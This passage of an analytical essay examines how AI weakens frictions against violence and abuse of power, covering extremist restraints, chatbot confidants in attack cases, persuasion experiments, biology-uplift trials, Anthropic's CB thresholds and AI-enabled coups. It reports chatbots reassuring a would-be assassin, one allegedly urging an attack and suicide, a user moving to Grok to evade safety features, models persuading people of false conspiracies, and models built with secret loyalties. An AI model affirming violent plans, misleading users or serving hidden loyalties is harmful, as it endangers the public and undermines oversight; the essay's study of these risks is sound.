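| Strategic | Would more violence work? | British National Party activists decided they couldn't out-fight their opponents, and turned to elections |
| Moral | Is it right? | Al-Qaeda's leaders listed people whom fighters must not attack |
| Self-image (which the typology calls "ego maintenance") | Are we that kind of people? | Islamic State's execution videos made some young British supporters doubt that it was a just cause |
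| Definition of the enemy | Whom are we fighting? | Some far-right activists distinguished left-wing militants from people selling left-wing newspapers |
| Organizational | What is the group set up to do? | Combat 18, a violent neo-Nazi group, used up its energy on internal feuds and fell apart |

Some of these brakes are deliberate frictions, such as an order to spare certain people. Others, such as Combat 18's feud, are natural frictions because nobody began them to protect the public. The typology describes the brakes but doesn't measure how well they work, and its examples include both successes and failures. After animal liberation activists set fire to a pub, a supporters' group withheld the money it usually gave to members on trial, and no similar attacks followed. Al-Qaeda's leaders tried and failed to restrain Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, their commander in Iraq. Busher and colleagues also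 warn that frequent use of the brakes may be a bad sign, because it can mean members are fighting over whether to escalate.

Nearly all these brakes depend on other people. Busher and colleagues expect most of the organizational brakes to be weakest in movements that encourage members to act without leaders. Someone who plans an attack alone with a chatbot still has a conscience and a self-image, but no leader to forbid the attack and no comrades who might withdraw their support. Lone attackers lacked those restraints before chatbots existed, and Billal's online group doesn't seem to have offered much dissent either. Chatbots probably make the most difference to people who would have lost interest without company.

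### What a tireless listener changes

A recruiter who spends ten hours on each prospect can handle about four a week, while a chatbot can talk to thousands of people at once at any hour. But an organized group still has to vet its recruits, so vetting then limits how many it can take in. Police can also use AI to play convincing recruits, which gives groups a reason to vet more carefully. Chatbots are therefore likely to help people who act alone more than they help groups grow.

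Jihadist and far-right networks also use AI widely to produce and translate propaganda, according to evidence cited in *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague (ICCT). More material would have made little difference to Billal, who already had more than he could read. It may matter more in languages that few propagandists speak.

AI's most important effect may be to change who hears about a plan. In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 people who had carried out or planned terrorist attacks alone or nearly alone. In 64% of cases, the person had told friends or relatives what they intended. An earlier study of 37 American school attacks, by the US Secret Service and Department of Education, found that at least one other person knew of the plan in 81% of them. These figures show that many attackers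 want to tell somebody, though not how often a warning works, since all 37 school attacks went ahead. Someone planning an attack can now tell a chatbot instead, and it won't be frightened or call their parents.

### The man who told only a chatbot

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer in the private grounds of Windsor Castle found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, wearing a metal mask and holding a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. The judge's sentencing remarks in *R v Chail* (Hilliard, 2023) set out Chail's exchanges with Sarai, an artificial friend he had created on the Replika app.

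The chatbot gave Chail neither the idea nor the weapon, because he joined Replika only on December 2, 2021. He said he had formed the plan early that year, mainly to avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which British-led troops killed hundreds of Indians. He applied for military and police jobs, partly to get closer to the royal family. He looked for a gun on the dark web and bought the crossbow on November 9.

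It gave him a confidant. On December 5 he told Sarai that he was an assassin, and asked whether she still loved him and thought him a good person. On December 13 he asked whether he was mad or delusional, and she said she didn't think so. On December 22 he asked about going after his target earlier than planned, and she reassured him that this would be all right. He told his family he was leaving to train with the Royal Marines, and wrote in his journal that he had been lying to almost everyone except Sarai. He sent about 30 people a video announcing his plan, but only four minutes before he surrendered, when he was already inside the grounds.

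Two psychiatrists who disagreed about much else thought the chatbot might have encouraged Chail. One said his loneliness and depression made him especially vulnerable to the chatbot, and the other said its supportive replies may have strengthened his intentions. The judge found that Chail had become psychotic by the day of the attack, but that the idea of killing the Queen came before his illness. He sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, beginning in a secure hospital, followed by five years on licence.

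The same chatbot may also have helped to stop him. On December 11, after Chail said he would probably die, Sarai told him that his purpose was to live. In a police interview two months after his arrest, he said he had remembered those words while hiding in the grounds and had walked out to give himself up. He had reason to claim that he had changed his mind, but the judge accepted his account. Sarai's remark was apparently not a deliberate safeguard, and on December 24, the day before the attack, it agreed that they would be united in death.

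### Chat records in later cases

ICCT has identified at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. The number will rise as AI use spreads, even if AI doesn't help the plotters, so it doesn't measure AI's contribution to the plots. Better evidence comes from cases in which courts have examined what the person and the chatbot wrote.

In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured 27 in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Victims' families and the provincial government sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had engaged with her violent fantasies. OpenAI had banned one of her accounts in June 2025, but a second stayed active, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records* (2026). In early December, a California judge ordered the release of her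 conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

OpenAI then quoted some of them in a court filing, which Mekelburg (2026) describes in *OpenAI Says Teen School Shooter Used Grok, Other AI Chatbots*. In October 2025, Van Rootselaar asked ChatGPT to compile everything it remembered about her so that she could give it to another AI model. She also wrote that she used Grok, a rival chatbot, to "avoid OpenAI's safety features". OpenAI is defending itself and chose which passages to quote. If the passages are representative, they show displacement, first to a second account and then to another company's product.

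The plaintiffs mainly complain that OpenAI knew of the danger and didn't warn the authorities. The human equivalent is a friend who hears about a plan and keeps quiet. A company can notice more than a friend because it can search every conversation, but without a procedure for calling the police, it may only close the account. OpenAI has since promised such procedures and better detection of banned users who return.

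A lawsuit against Google alleges that its Gemini chatbot drew Jonathan Gavalas into a delusion, pushed him to stage a mass-casualty attack near Miami's airport and, when that failed, encouraged him to take his own life, The New Republic reports. Google says the conversations were part of a long role-play. So far the allegation is only one side's account, but if it is true, Gemini went further than Chail's chatbot by supplying the violent idea itself.

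Other courts have dealt with less developed plans. A Sydney teenager who had just turned 14 when he committed his offenses in 2024 said he had used AI to plan an attack, according to Hindustan Times' *Teen who admitted planning terror attack in Sydney says he used AI* (2026). He too said he first saw extremist material on TikTok. VOL.AT reports that a court in Vienna convicted a young man of belonging to a terrorist association, among other offenses. He had discussed with ChatGPT how to make and store explosives, but the court acquitted him of training for terrorism because it found no evidence that he was preparing a specific crime.

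In these cases AI seems to have provided company, planning help or both, and it is hard to tell whether it made anyone violent who would otherwise have stayed peaceful. The evidence on whether AI makes attackers more capable is a little clearer for organized groups. ICCT describes interviews by Cambridge researchers in which Boko Haram militants said they used chatbots heavily, including to make their explosives more powerful. These men were already fighting, so AI weakened the friction created by their lack of skill without having to change their beliefs.

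### Experiments on persuasion

Experiments, unlike court cases, can show whether a chatbot causes people to change their minds. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published a study of 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it, then had a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against that evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. Belief hardly changed in a control group that discussed something unrelated. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) examines theories about events that are still developing.

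Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much larger study in 2025, with nearly 77,000 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. A conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from it. Tailoring the arguments to a person's background added little. Models persuaded mostly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. A recruiter's chatbot might therefore gain more from having an answer to every objection than from studying a prospect.

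Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a chatbot can persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100, then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. Fact-checking software rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

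| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Change when told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| GPT-4o as released | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

On average, GPT-4o was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth than when it argued against it, and its ordinary safeguards made no clear difference. Participants also found GPT-4o more collaborative when it argued for their theory, which suggests why an agreeable chatbot might be more attractive than a skeptical friend. Telling the model to be accurate removed about two-thirds of the harmful effect, and the rest remained because the model could still mislead people with selected facts.

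In a seventh test, by contrast, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theories when Costello and colleagues told it to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points. The result shows what a developer can achieve, but newer models have since replaced all the models tested, so it doesn't show how today's chatbots behave.

The harmful effect was also reversible. After the conversation, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief ended up about six points lower than before the first conversation. But someone persuaded by an extremist is unlikely to get a correction minutes later.

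### From a changed mind to an attack

None of these experiments measured willingness to hurt anyone. The last study by Costello and colleagues came closest to measuring action. It asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. After the chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favor fell by 24 percentage points. When the chatbot argued for the theory, the share rose by only 4 to 9 points with three of the four models, too little to rule out chance. If a large change in belief barely affects what people are willing to post, that change is weak evidence that they would commit violence.

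Scale could still make a small effect matter. Suppose one believer in 10,000 ever becomes violent, and a chatbot creates 50,000 new believers. If the new believers are as likely to become violent as existing ones, about five of them will. The number would be lower if people the chatbot recently persuaded are less committed than those who found their own way to the belief, as they may well be. It would be higher if the chatbot also encouraged them to act. Surveys of belief can't show how many will become violent.

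The five are also hard to pick out. Many attackers are isolated, anxious or angry, but so are millions of harmless people. A company might have 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. If its monitor catches 99 of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, the company has 99 real cases and about 100,000 false alarms, so roughly one flagged user in 1,000 is dangerous. For even half the flags to be right, the monitor could wrongly flag only one harmless user in a million.

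Standard risk scores have a related weakness. Billal's indicated a low general likelihood of reoffending because they did not account for his ideology or how quickly he had escalated. A probation officer who considered both, and his attempt to buy a gun, judged the risk of serious harm very high. Actions such as seeking a weapon or researching targets are better signs of danger than beliefs because far fewer harmless people take them, but waiting for them leaves less time to intervene.

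A chatbot can respond to weak signs in ways that the police can't. It can disagree with a violent idea, refuse to help or urge the user to talk to someone, and a false alarm then does little harm to the other 999 people. Chail gave his chatbot several chances to disagree when he kept asking whether he was mad and whether he was still a good person. But this works only while the person keeps using a chatbot that objects, and by OpenAI's account, Van Rootselaar had already found one that she expected to say yes.

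## Information hazards: from published facts to usable knowledge

Someone who wants to cause serious harm may need technical knowledge, much of which is already in libraries and on the internet. But a published fact is useful only to a person who can find, understand and apply it. The effort this takes is a natural friction, and AI can reduce it without revealing any secrets.

### Kinds of information hazard

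Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His paper is a catalogue, and it doesn't estimate how common these risks are or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. Four of his types matter most here:

- Data hazards come from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ.
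- Idea hazards come from a general idea without the details. Simply demonstrating that something is possible can help others to repeat it.
- Attention hazards come from pointing out which known facts are the most dangerous.
- Template hazards come from an example that people imitate, such as a bad role model.

Repeating public information can do harm by drawing attention to it, which is called an attention hazard. There are countless ways to hurt people, so an attacker has to search for an effective one, and experts who publicly discuss a country's worst vulnerabilities do some of that searching for him. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

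In all four types, someone learns or notices something because another person revealed it, discussed it or set an example. An AI model can increase the risk even if nobody publishes anything new, because it can do the searching. It also makes ideas more dangerous when the details are missing. Bostrom writes that an idea may be all the guidance "a suitably prepared developer" needs, and a model can give some of that preparation to people who lack it. Keeping only the details secret therefore protects less than it used to.

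### The work between a fact and its use

Five kinds of work separate a published fact from a person who can act on it.

| Work | Why publication isn't enough | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The reader doesn't know what the document is called, or can't read its language | Searches from a plain description, and translates |
| Selecting | Sources conflict, and some are wrong or out of date | Compares them, though it may choose badly |
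| Combining | The pieces come from different fields and don't fit together | Writes the plan or the connecting code |
| Troubleshooting | Instructions mostly describe what happens when things go right | Suggests what went wrong and what to try next |
| Practice | Hands and eyes learn by repetition | Gives advice, but can't do the repetition |

How much AI speeds up a project depends on how much of the work is hands-on practice. Suppose a project takes a beginner 1,000 hours, 400 of which are practice. If AI makes the other 600 hours of work ten times faster, the project takes 60 + 400 = 460 hours. Even if AI reduced the 600 hours to nothing, the project would still take 400 hours, which is only 2.5 times as fast. With the same tenfold speedup, a software project that needed only the 600 hours of other work would take 60 hours.

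### Two factoring records

Code-breaking is a harmless example that involves almost no hands-on practice. RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number. The company behind RSA published a list of such large numbers as a challenge. In February 2020 the record reached 829 bits, or 250 digits, and it stood for six and a half years. Eric Lu factored the 260-digit number RSA-260 on September 3, 2026, according to PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026). Sixteen days later Stephen Weis factored a number of 896 bits, or 270 digits.

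Lu and Weis each used a coding agent made by their own employer, Cognition and Anthropic respectively. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines. The fastest published method for ordinary computers, the number field sieve, is more than 30 years old. The work it takes grows roughly in proportion to

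exp(1.92 × ∛(ln *n* × (ln ln *n*)²))

where *n* is the number to factor. By this formula, RSA-260 takes about 2.6 times as much work as the 2020 record, and the 896-bit number about seven times as much. Processors improved a great deal over the same years, so both numbers were probably within reach of a large company well before 2026. The main friction seems to have been engineering labor, since few people would do so much specialist programming to factor a number with no practical value.

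Hardware is still a friction, because most people don't have enough processors to repeat either feat. Weis said many organizations with data centers full of them could now break 1024-bit keys, though the formula implies this would take about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit record.

### From scattered details to a name

Researchers have known for decades that a few details can identify a person. A zip code, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of Americans, according to a well-known early estimate. Using such details to identify the owner of a pseudonymous account was harder, because it took either structured data or a skilled investigator.

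The AI agent that Lermen and colleagues tested on Hacker News users also tried to identify two smaller groups of Reddit users. It correctly named 25% to 52% of them, and 72% to 90% of the names it gave were right. The agent experiments cost less than $2,000 in total.

In a larger and stricter test, which required 99% of the matches to be correct, a system built from language models linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1% for an older method. When the system only searched for likely matches and no model compared them, it linked 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from choosing among the candidates rather than finding them.

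Practical obscurity still protects some people. At the same standard, the system linked only 2.8% of Reddit users across different film communities, though the older method linked none. Most of these tests also assumed that every account had a match in the data. An attacker who can't assume that will make more mistakes or have to leave more accounts unnamed.

### What weapons scientists couldn't write down

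Unlike factoring software and user profiles, which are entirely digital, weapons programs also need tacit knowledge, the part of skill that is hard to write down. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known case for its importance in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The American bomb designers they interviewed described judgment that newcomers needed years to learn from senior colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if a whole generation of designers retired without successors, nuclear weapons would be partly "uninvented", and a country that wanted them again would have to rediscover much of the craft, even with the old documents.

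The early nuclear bomb programs give them some support. The United States took about three years to build its first bomb. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies and still needed four years after the war. Britain, some of whose scientists had worked on the American project, took about five. If written knowledge had been the main obstacle, the later programs should have been quicker. But much of the time went into producing nuclear material, and neither country could spend as freely as the United States, so these timelines don't show how much of the delay was due to missing skill.

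An American experiment in the 1960s suggests that newcomers can reconstruct part of what experts know. The weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design in about three years, though they didn't have to build it.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar argument about biology in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. Living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, so she considers specialized knowledge the greatest barrier. She argues that a program succeeds only if its members keep creating knowledge and passing it on. That takes stable teams that talk freely, but a secret program has to keep people apart and discourage questions. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained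 scientists, but its biological weapons program failed. The cult later killed 14 people in Tokyo with sarin, a chemical weapon.

AI could weaken this barrier in a way that a library can't, because someone working in secret can't ask colleagues why an experiment failed but can ask a model. Amodei worries more about this kind of help than about the fixed facts a model can provide. He compares it to technical support for someone who knows little about computers, but lasting weeks or months. Whether his fear is justified depends on how much tacit knowledge people can acquire through conversation. Some of it is advice that nobody bothered to write down, which a model may be able to work out, but a steady hand or an eye for a healthy sample takes practice.

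### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks. Together, the tasks represented making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the trial used a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Participants knew the goal of each task but had to work out the method and choose the materials themselves.

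The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, and the difference was not significant. None of the individual tasks showed a clear difference across all participants either.

Success rates were nevertheless higher with AI in four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without it. That gap narrowly missed statistical significance overall, but it was significant among those who attended nearly every session. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

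Some results don't fit the usual account of tacit knowledge. People normally learn to grow cells from a mentor, so the researchers expected beginners to struggle, yet more than half of those with only the internet succeeded. Assembling DNA was one of the tasks most people failed. It depended heavily on choosing the right pieces and chemicals, and the models often suggested the wrong ones. The obstacle was partly a lack of knowledge rather than manual skill, so a more accurate model could reduce it.

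Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Participants with access to the models lost confidence in them, while those without access became more convinced that a model would have helped.

### Did AI double or triple the chance of success?

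Amodei's assessment of models from the same period is more alarming. He says Anthropic's measurements up to mid-2025 showed that models might already provide substantial uplift "in several relevant areas, perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". He also thinks models are approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not biology, through the whole process of producing a biological weapon.

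He doesn't identify the measurements. They probably include results from a trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025 for its model Claude Opus 4, in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found an even larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), where beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without on biology problems that can be worked on at a computer. But the beginners with models did worse than the models alone, so they were not getting all the help the models could give.

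| Evidence | What people had to do | Result with AI compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Knight and colleagues | Solve biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Anthropic's Opus 4 trial | Write a plan | About 2.5 times the score |
| Hong and colleagues | Carry out laboratory work | About 1.4 times the success rate per task, but possibly no benefit |

The measured effect is smaller for laboratory work than for work on a screen. The studies used different people and models, so the comparison is rough, but we would expect this pattern if AI helps more with finding and combining information than with practical work. A high-scoring plan can also contain an error that would ruin the project.

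Hong and colleagues' result doesn't rule out a doubling either. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% did. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the low numbers, the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks. Their best estimate was that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a doubling but not a tripling.

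The range applies only to beginners using 2025 models in that setting, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case. Two in five participants with access to AI never gave it an image, though a photograph could help a model spot a problem. More practiced users might have gained more. But participants also faced fewer obstacles than someone starting from nothing, because the trial provided an equipped laboratory and left out acquiring materials, a stage at which a company that makes DNA to order may screen the request.

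### Anthropic's two thresholds

AI companies have to decide which safeguards to use before the evidence is complete. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain known weapons capable of catastrophic damage and use them. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts that even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

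In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it was hard to be sure whether the model passed CB-1, but "conservatively" treated it as having done so. That decision is compatible with Hong and colleagues' result, even leaving aside the year of progress between the models. A company can add safeguards because it can't rule out a danger, while researchers running a trial report a significant effect only if the evidence for one is strong.

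In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 didn't cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.1, and kept the extra biology restrictions it had introduced with Mythos 5.

One exercise shows how far AI can close an expertise gap in planning. Anthropic and an outside group asked five teams to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Each team had a PhD biologist and a specialist in using language models, but only two of the biologists were experts in plant disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from the experts, and the best team without an expert beat one of the two expert teams on every measure. The experts kept a small advantage because they noticed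 technical problems that the model missed.

Mythos 5.1's errors were the main reason for deciding that it hadn't crossed CB-2. It rarely produced new ideas, presented guesses as figures and dismissed practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Users who knew enough to object usually caught these mistakes, while others carried them into their plans. More reliable models would remove much of this friction, as they would for the beginners on the crime forums.

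MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticizes the decision for relying heavily on tests with human participants. These tests are slow, and they can underestimate a model if the participants don't use it well. Automated tests, however, can overestimate a model. For example, Mythos 5.1 matched leading human specialists in designing genetic sequences on a computer, but this doesn't show that anyone could build a weapon with its help.

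Anthropic decided in November that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees, but quotes results that show the time friction falling. Participants worked for 16 hours with the model, and graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it. The estimate for a slightly earlier model was 8.4 days. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to say what result would have crossed the threshold, and doubts that its method would reveal a sudden jump in advance.

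Anthropic has responded by restricting access according to the user. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products share an underlying model. The general public gets Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organizations doing beneficial research can apply for Mythos. This deliberate friction affects only people who use Anthropic's models.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding warning levels between the two thresholds, based on which bottlenecks a model has reduced. Hong and colleagues' data show why that could be useful. Tracking each step showed that people with AI got further before they failed, although counting only those who finished would have suggested that AI made no difference.

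## Harms that once needed many willing people

Nobody can carry out a coup alone, even if they have read how one works. It takes people to drive the vehicles, guard the television station, draft the decrees and pay the troops. Mass repression takes police and record-keepers, and a large fraud takes clerks and programmers to keep the false accounts consistent. Any of these people can refuse, delay or reveal the plan, much as members of extremist groups sometimes restrain one another. This need for cooperation is a natural friction, since armies and companies weren't made labor-intensive to prevent such crimes.

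Bernard Madoff's investment fraud depended on two programmers, Jerome O'Hara and George Perez, whose software produced false trading records. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, they told Madoff in 2006 that they would stop generating the records. But instead of going to the police, they took more money and changed the software so that other employees could generate the records, and the fraud lasted another two years.

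Other insiders do sometimes report wrongdoing. In its 2024 report on workplace fraud, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that 43% of cases came to light through a tip, and that employees supplied about half of the tips. The figures cover only frauds that somebody discovered, so they can't show how often everyone keeps quiet.

### The arithmetic of a secret

Suppose each participant in a plot has a 2% chance per year of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people does so is

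1 − 0.98ⁿ

The yearly risk is 64% for 50 people and 6% for three. Over three years, it rises to 95% and 17%. A plotter who could replace 47 accomplices with AI would cut the yearly risk by about nine-tenths.

Real conspirators don't decide independently. Fear or loyalty may keep all of them quiet at once, and an organizer can divide the work so that few people understand it.

| Invented example: chance of exposure in a year | 50 people | 3 people |
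|---|---|---|
| Everyone has an independent 2% chance | 64% | 6% |
| In half of plots everyone is too frightened to talk; in the other half each has a 4% chance | 44% | 6% |
| Only five of the 50 know enough to expose the plan; all three do in the small group | 10% | 6% |

The average person is equally likely to talk in both rows, but the large group is much safer in the second because the potential informers are concentrated in half of the plots. AI therefore adds less secrecy to a plot that fear or compartments already protect. But an organizer who needs only three people can choose the three most loyal, so the risk of exposure may be well below 6%.

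### Refusal and replacement

One informer can expose a plot, but one refusal stops it only if the organizers can't find somebody else. If nine in ten people would obey an unlawful order, a plan that needs 50 particular people has a 0.5% chance of getting them all. If the organizers have 60 people for the same 50 jobs, and those who refuse merely step aside, the chance of filling every job is 97%.

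In July 1942, a German police unit had plenty of men to replace those who refused to kill. The historian Christopher Browning describes in *Ordinary Men* (1992) how the commander of Reserve Police Battalion 101 told his roughly 500 men to murder the Jews of Józefów, in Poland, and offered to excuse those who didn't feel up to it. About a dozen accepted the offer. More dropped out during the shooting, but the battalion still killed about 1,500 people that day.

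Stanley Milgram's experiments suggest why clerks may be even more compliant than gunmen. In the best-known version, published in 1963, 26 of 40 men followed instructions to give a stranger what they were told were electric shocks, up to 450 volts. When someone else pressed the switch and the participant only helped, 37 of 40 continued to the end. But when two other helpers, who were actors, refused to go on, only four of 40 participants continued to the end. Some participants later said they had doubted the shocks were real, so the exact rates are uncertain.

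This evidence supports the objection that the need for cooperation was never a strong check. But perpetrators treated people's reluctance as an obstacle. Nazi leaders turned from shooting to gas partly because killing at close range distressed the men who did it. Even a weak check can stop a hurried plan if the person who refuses is hard to replace in time.

### Martial law in Seoul

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at 10:27 p.m. on December 3, 2024. The National Assembly could vote the decree down, so he had to act quickly to stop its members from meeting. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that he chose an hour when the building would be empty.

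*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused three times to let helicopters carrying special forces enter Seoul's airspace because he couldn't get a clear answer about the purpose of the flight. His refusals delayed the troops by 40 minutes. Around 1 a.m., 190 of the 300 lawmakers met and voted to end martial law.

Won also names lawyers and commanders who refused. The Korea Times (2024) reported on soldiers who stalled at the election commission. Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024) covers Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the army's special forces. The table's last column is an estimate of what AI could take over.

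| Who | What they did | Could AI do the job instead? |
|---|---|---|
| The colonel controlling the airspace | Refused the helicopters | Yes, it is screen work |
| Seven military lawyers | Objected to seizing the election commission's servers | Yes, it can draft a legal justification |
| Kwak, the special forces chief | Sent troops to the Assembly, but defied an order to drag lawmakers out | Can pass on the order; the troops must still obey |
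| Soldiers at the election commission | Ate instant noodles at a nearby shop until the vote was over | Not without capable robots |

The helicopters still arrived at 11:40 p.m., about 80 minutes before the vote, so the delay in the air wasn't enough by itself, and the soldiers' restraint on the ground probably mattered at least as much. The Washington Times (2024) judged that lawmakers couldn't have voted if the troops had used force, but it also described crowds jostling the soldiers and unarmed lawmakers making them back down. Just Security also credits the people who barricaded the entrances.

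Many officials obeyed. Newsday reports that the Constitutional Court found the national police chief had carried out orders he knew were unlawful. Weeks later, Yoon used his presidential guards to resist arrest. In July 2026, the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence against him for offenses that included this resistance (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). Yoon was also appealing a life sentence for rebellion at the time.

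The refusals may have had a common cause. A lawmaker quoted in Semafor's *South Korea's military resisted martial law attempt* (2024) said the troops had deliberately moved slowly, perhaps because they knew that participants in earlier coups had been prosecuted. The 1st Airborne Brigade played a pivotal part in the coup of December 12, 1979, according to Korea Daily's *Martial law forces of millennials and Gen Z resist unreasonable orders*. But The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) recounts that in 2024 the brigade's commander kept live ammunition away from his troops and told them to avoid civilians.

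Refusal has helped defeat other coups. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and rebel troops seized Berlin, but senior civil servants wouldn't work for him and the central bank wouldn't give him money. A general strike completed his defeat within days. In August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. But refusal doesn't always protect democracy. Most of the German army's commanders had refused to defend the elected government against Kapp.

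Such cases don't show how often refusal works, because historians notice dramatic failures more easily than plots that nobody would join.

### What AI workers change

Amodei argues that an autocracy can be only as repressive as the people who carry out its orders will tolerate, and that AI would remove this limit. He also worries about democracies, because their safeguards against turning the army or intelligence services on citizens depend partly on how many people that would take. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few "fingers on the button" will be needed, so a handful of people could operate a drone army.

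Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the fullest version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organization Forethought. They identify three main dangers. A head of state or company could deploy AI workers that are loyal to one person instead of to the law. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model, which would spread through the army and government as they adopted the model for ordinary reasons. A few people could have sole access to the most capable systems for planning, persuasion or cyberattack. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against AI helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions that can check one another access to powerful systems.

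Their argument is partly a forecast. An army that relies on human soldiers still needs them to obey, and current AI mainly replaces people who work at a screen. The Korean table suggests that replacing those people could already matter. With automated airspace control and compliant legal advice, Yoon's troops might have arrived 40 minutes earlier, though they would still have had to decide what to do with the lawmakers.

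Software could keep that check. Colonel Kim was following a procedure when he asked about the purpose of the flight, and an automated system could require an answer too. But whoever controls the system could switch the requirement off without persuading a colonel.

### Claude as one of the "many hands"

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training them. It argues that people trying to seize power illegitimately have always needed soldiers, officials and citizens to go along, and that this need "acts as a natural check". Advanced AI could remove the check by doing the work of those soldiers, officials and citizens, so the constitution proposes to rebuild part of that check inside the AI.

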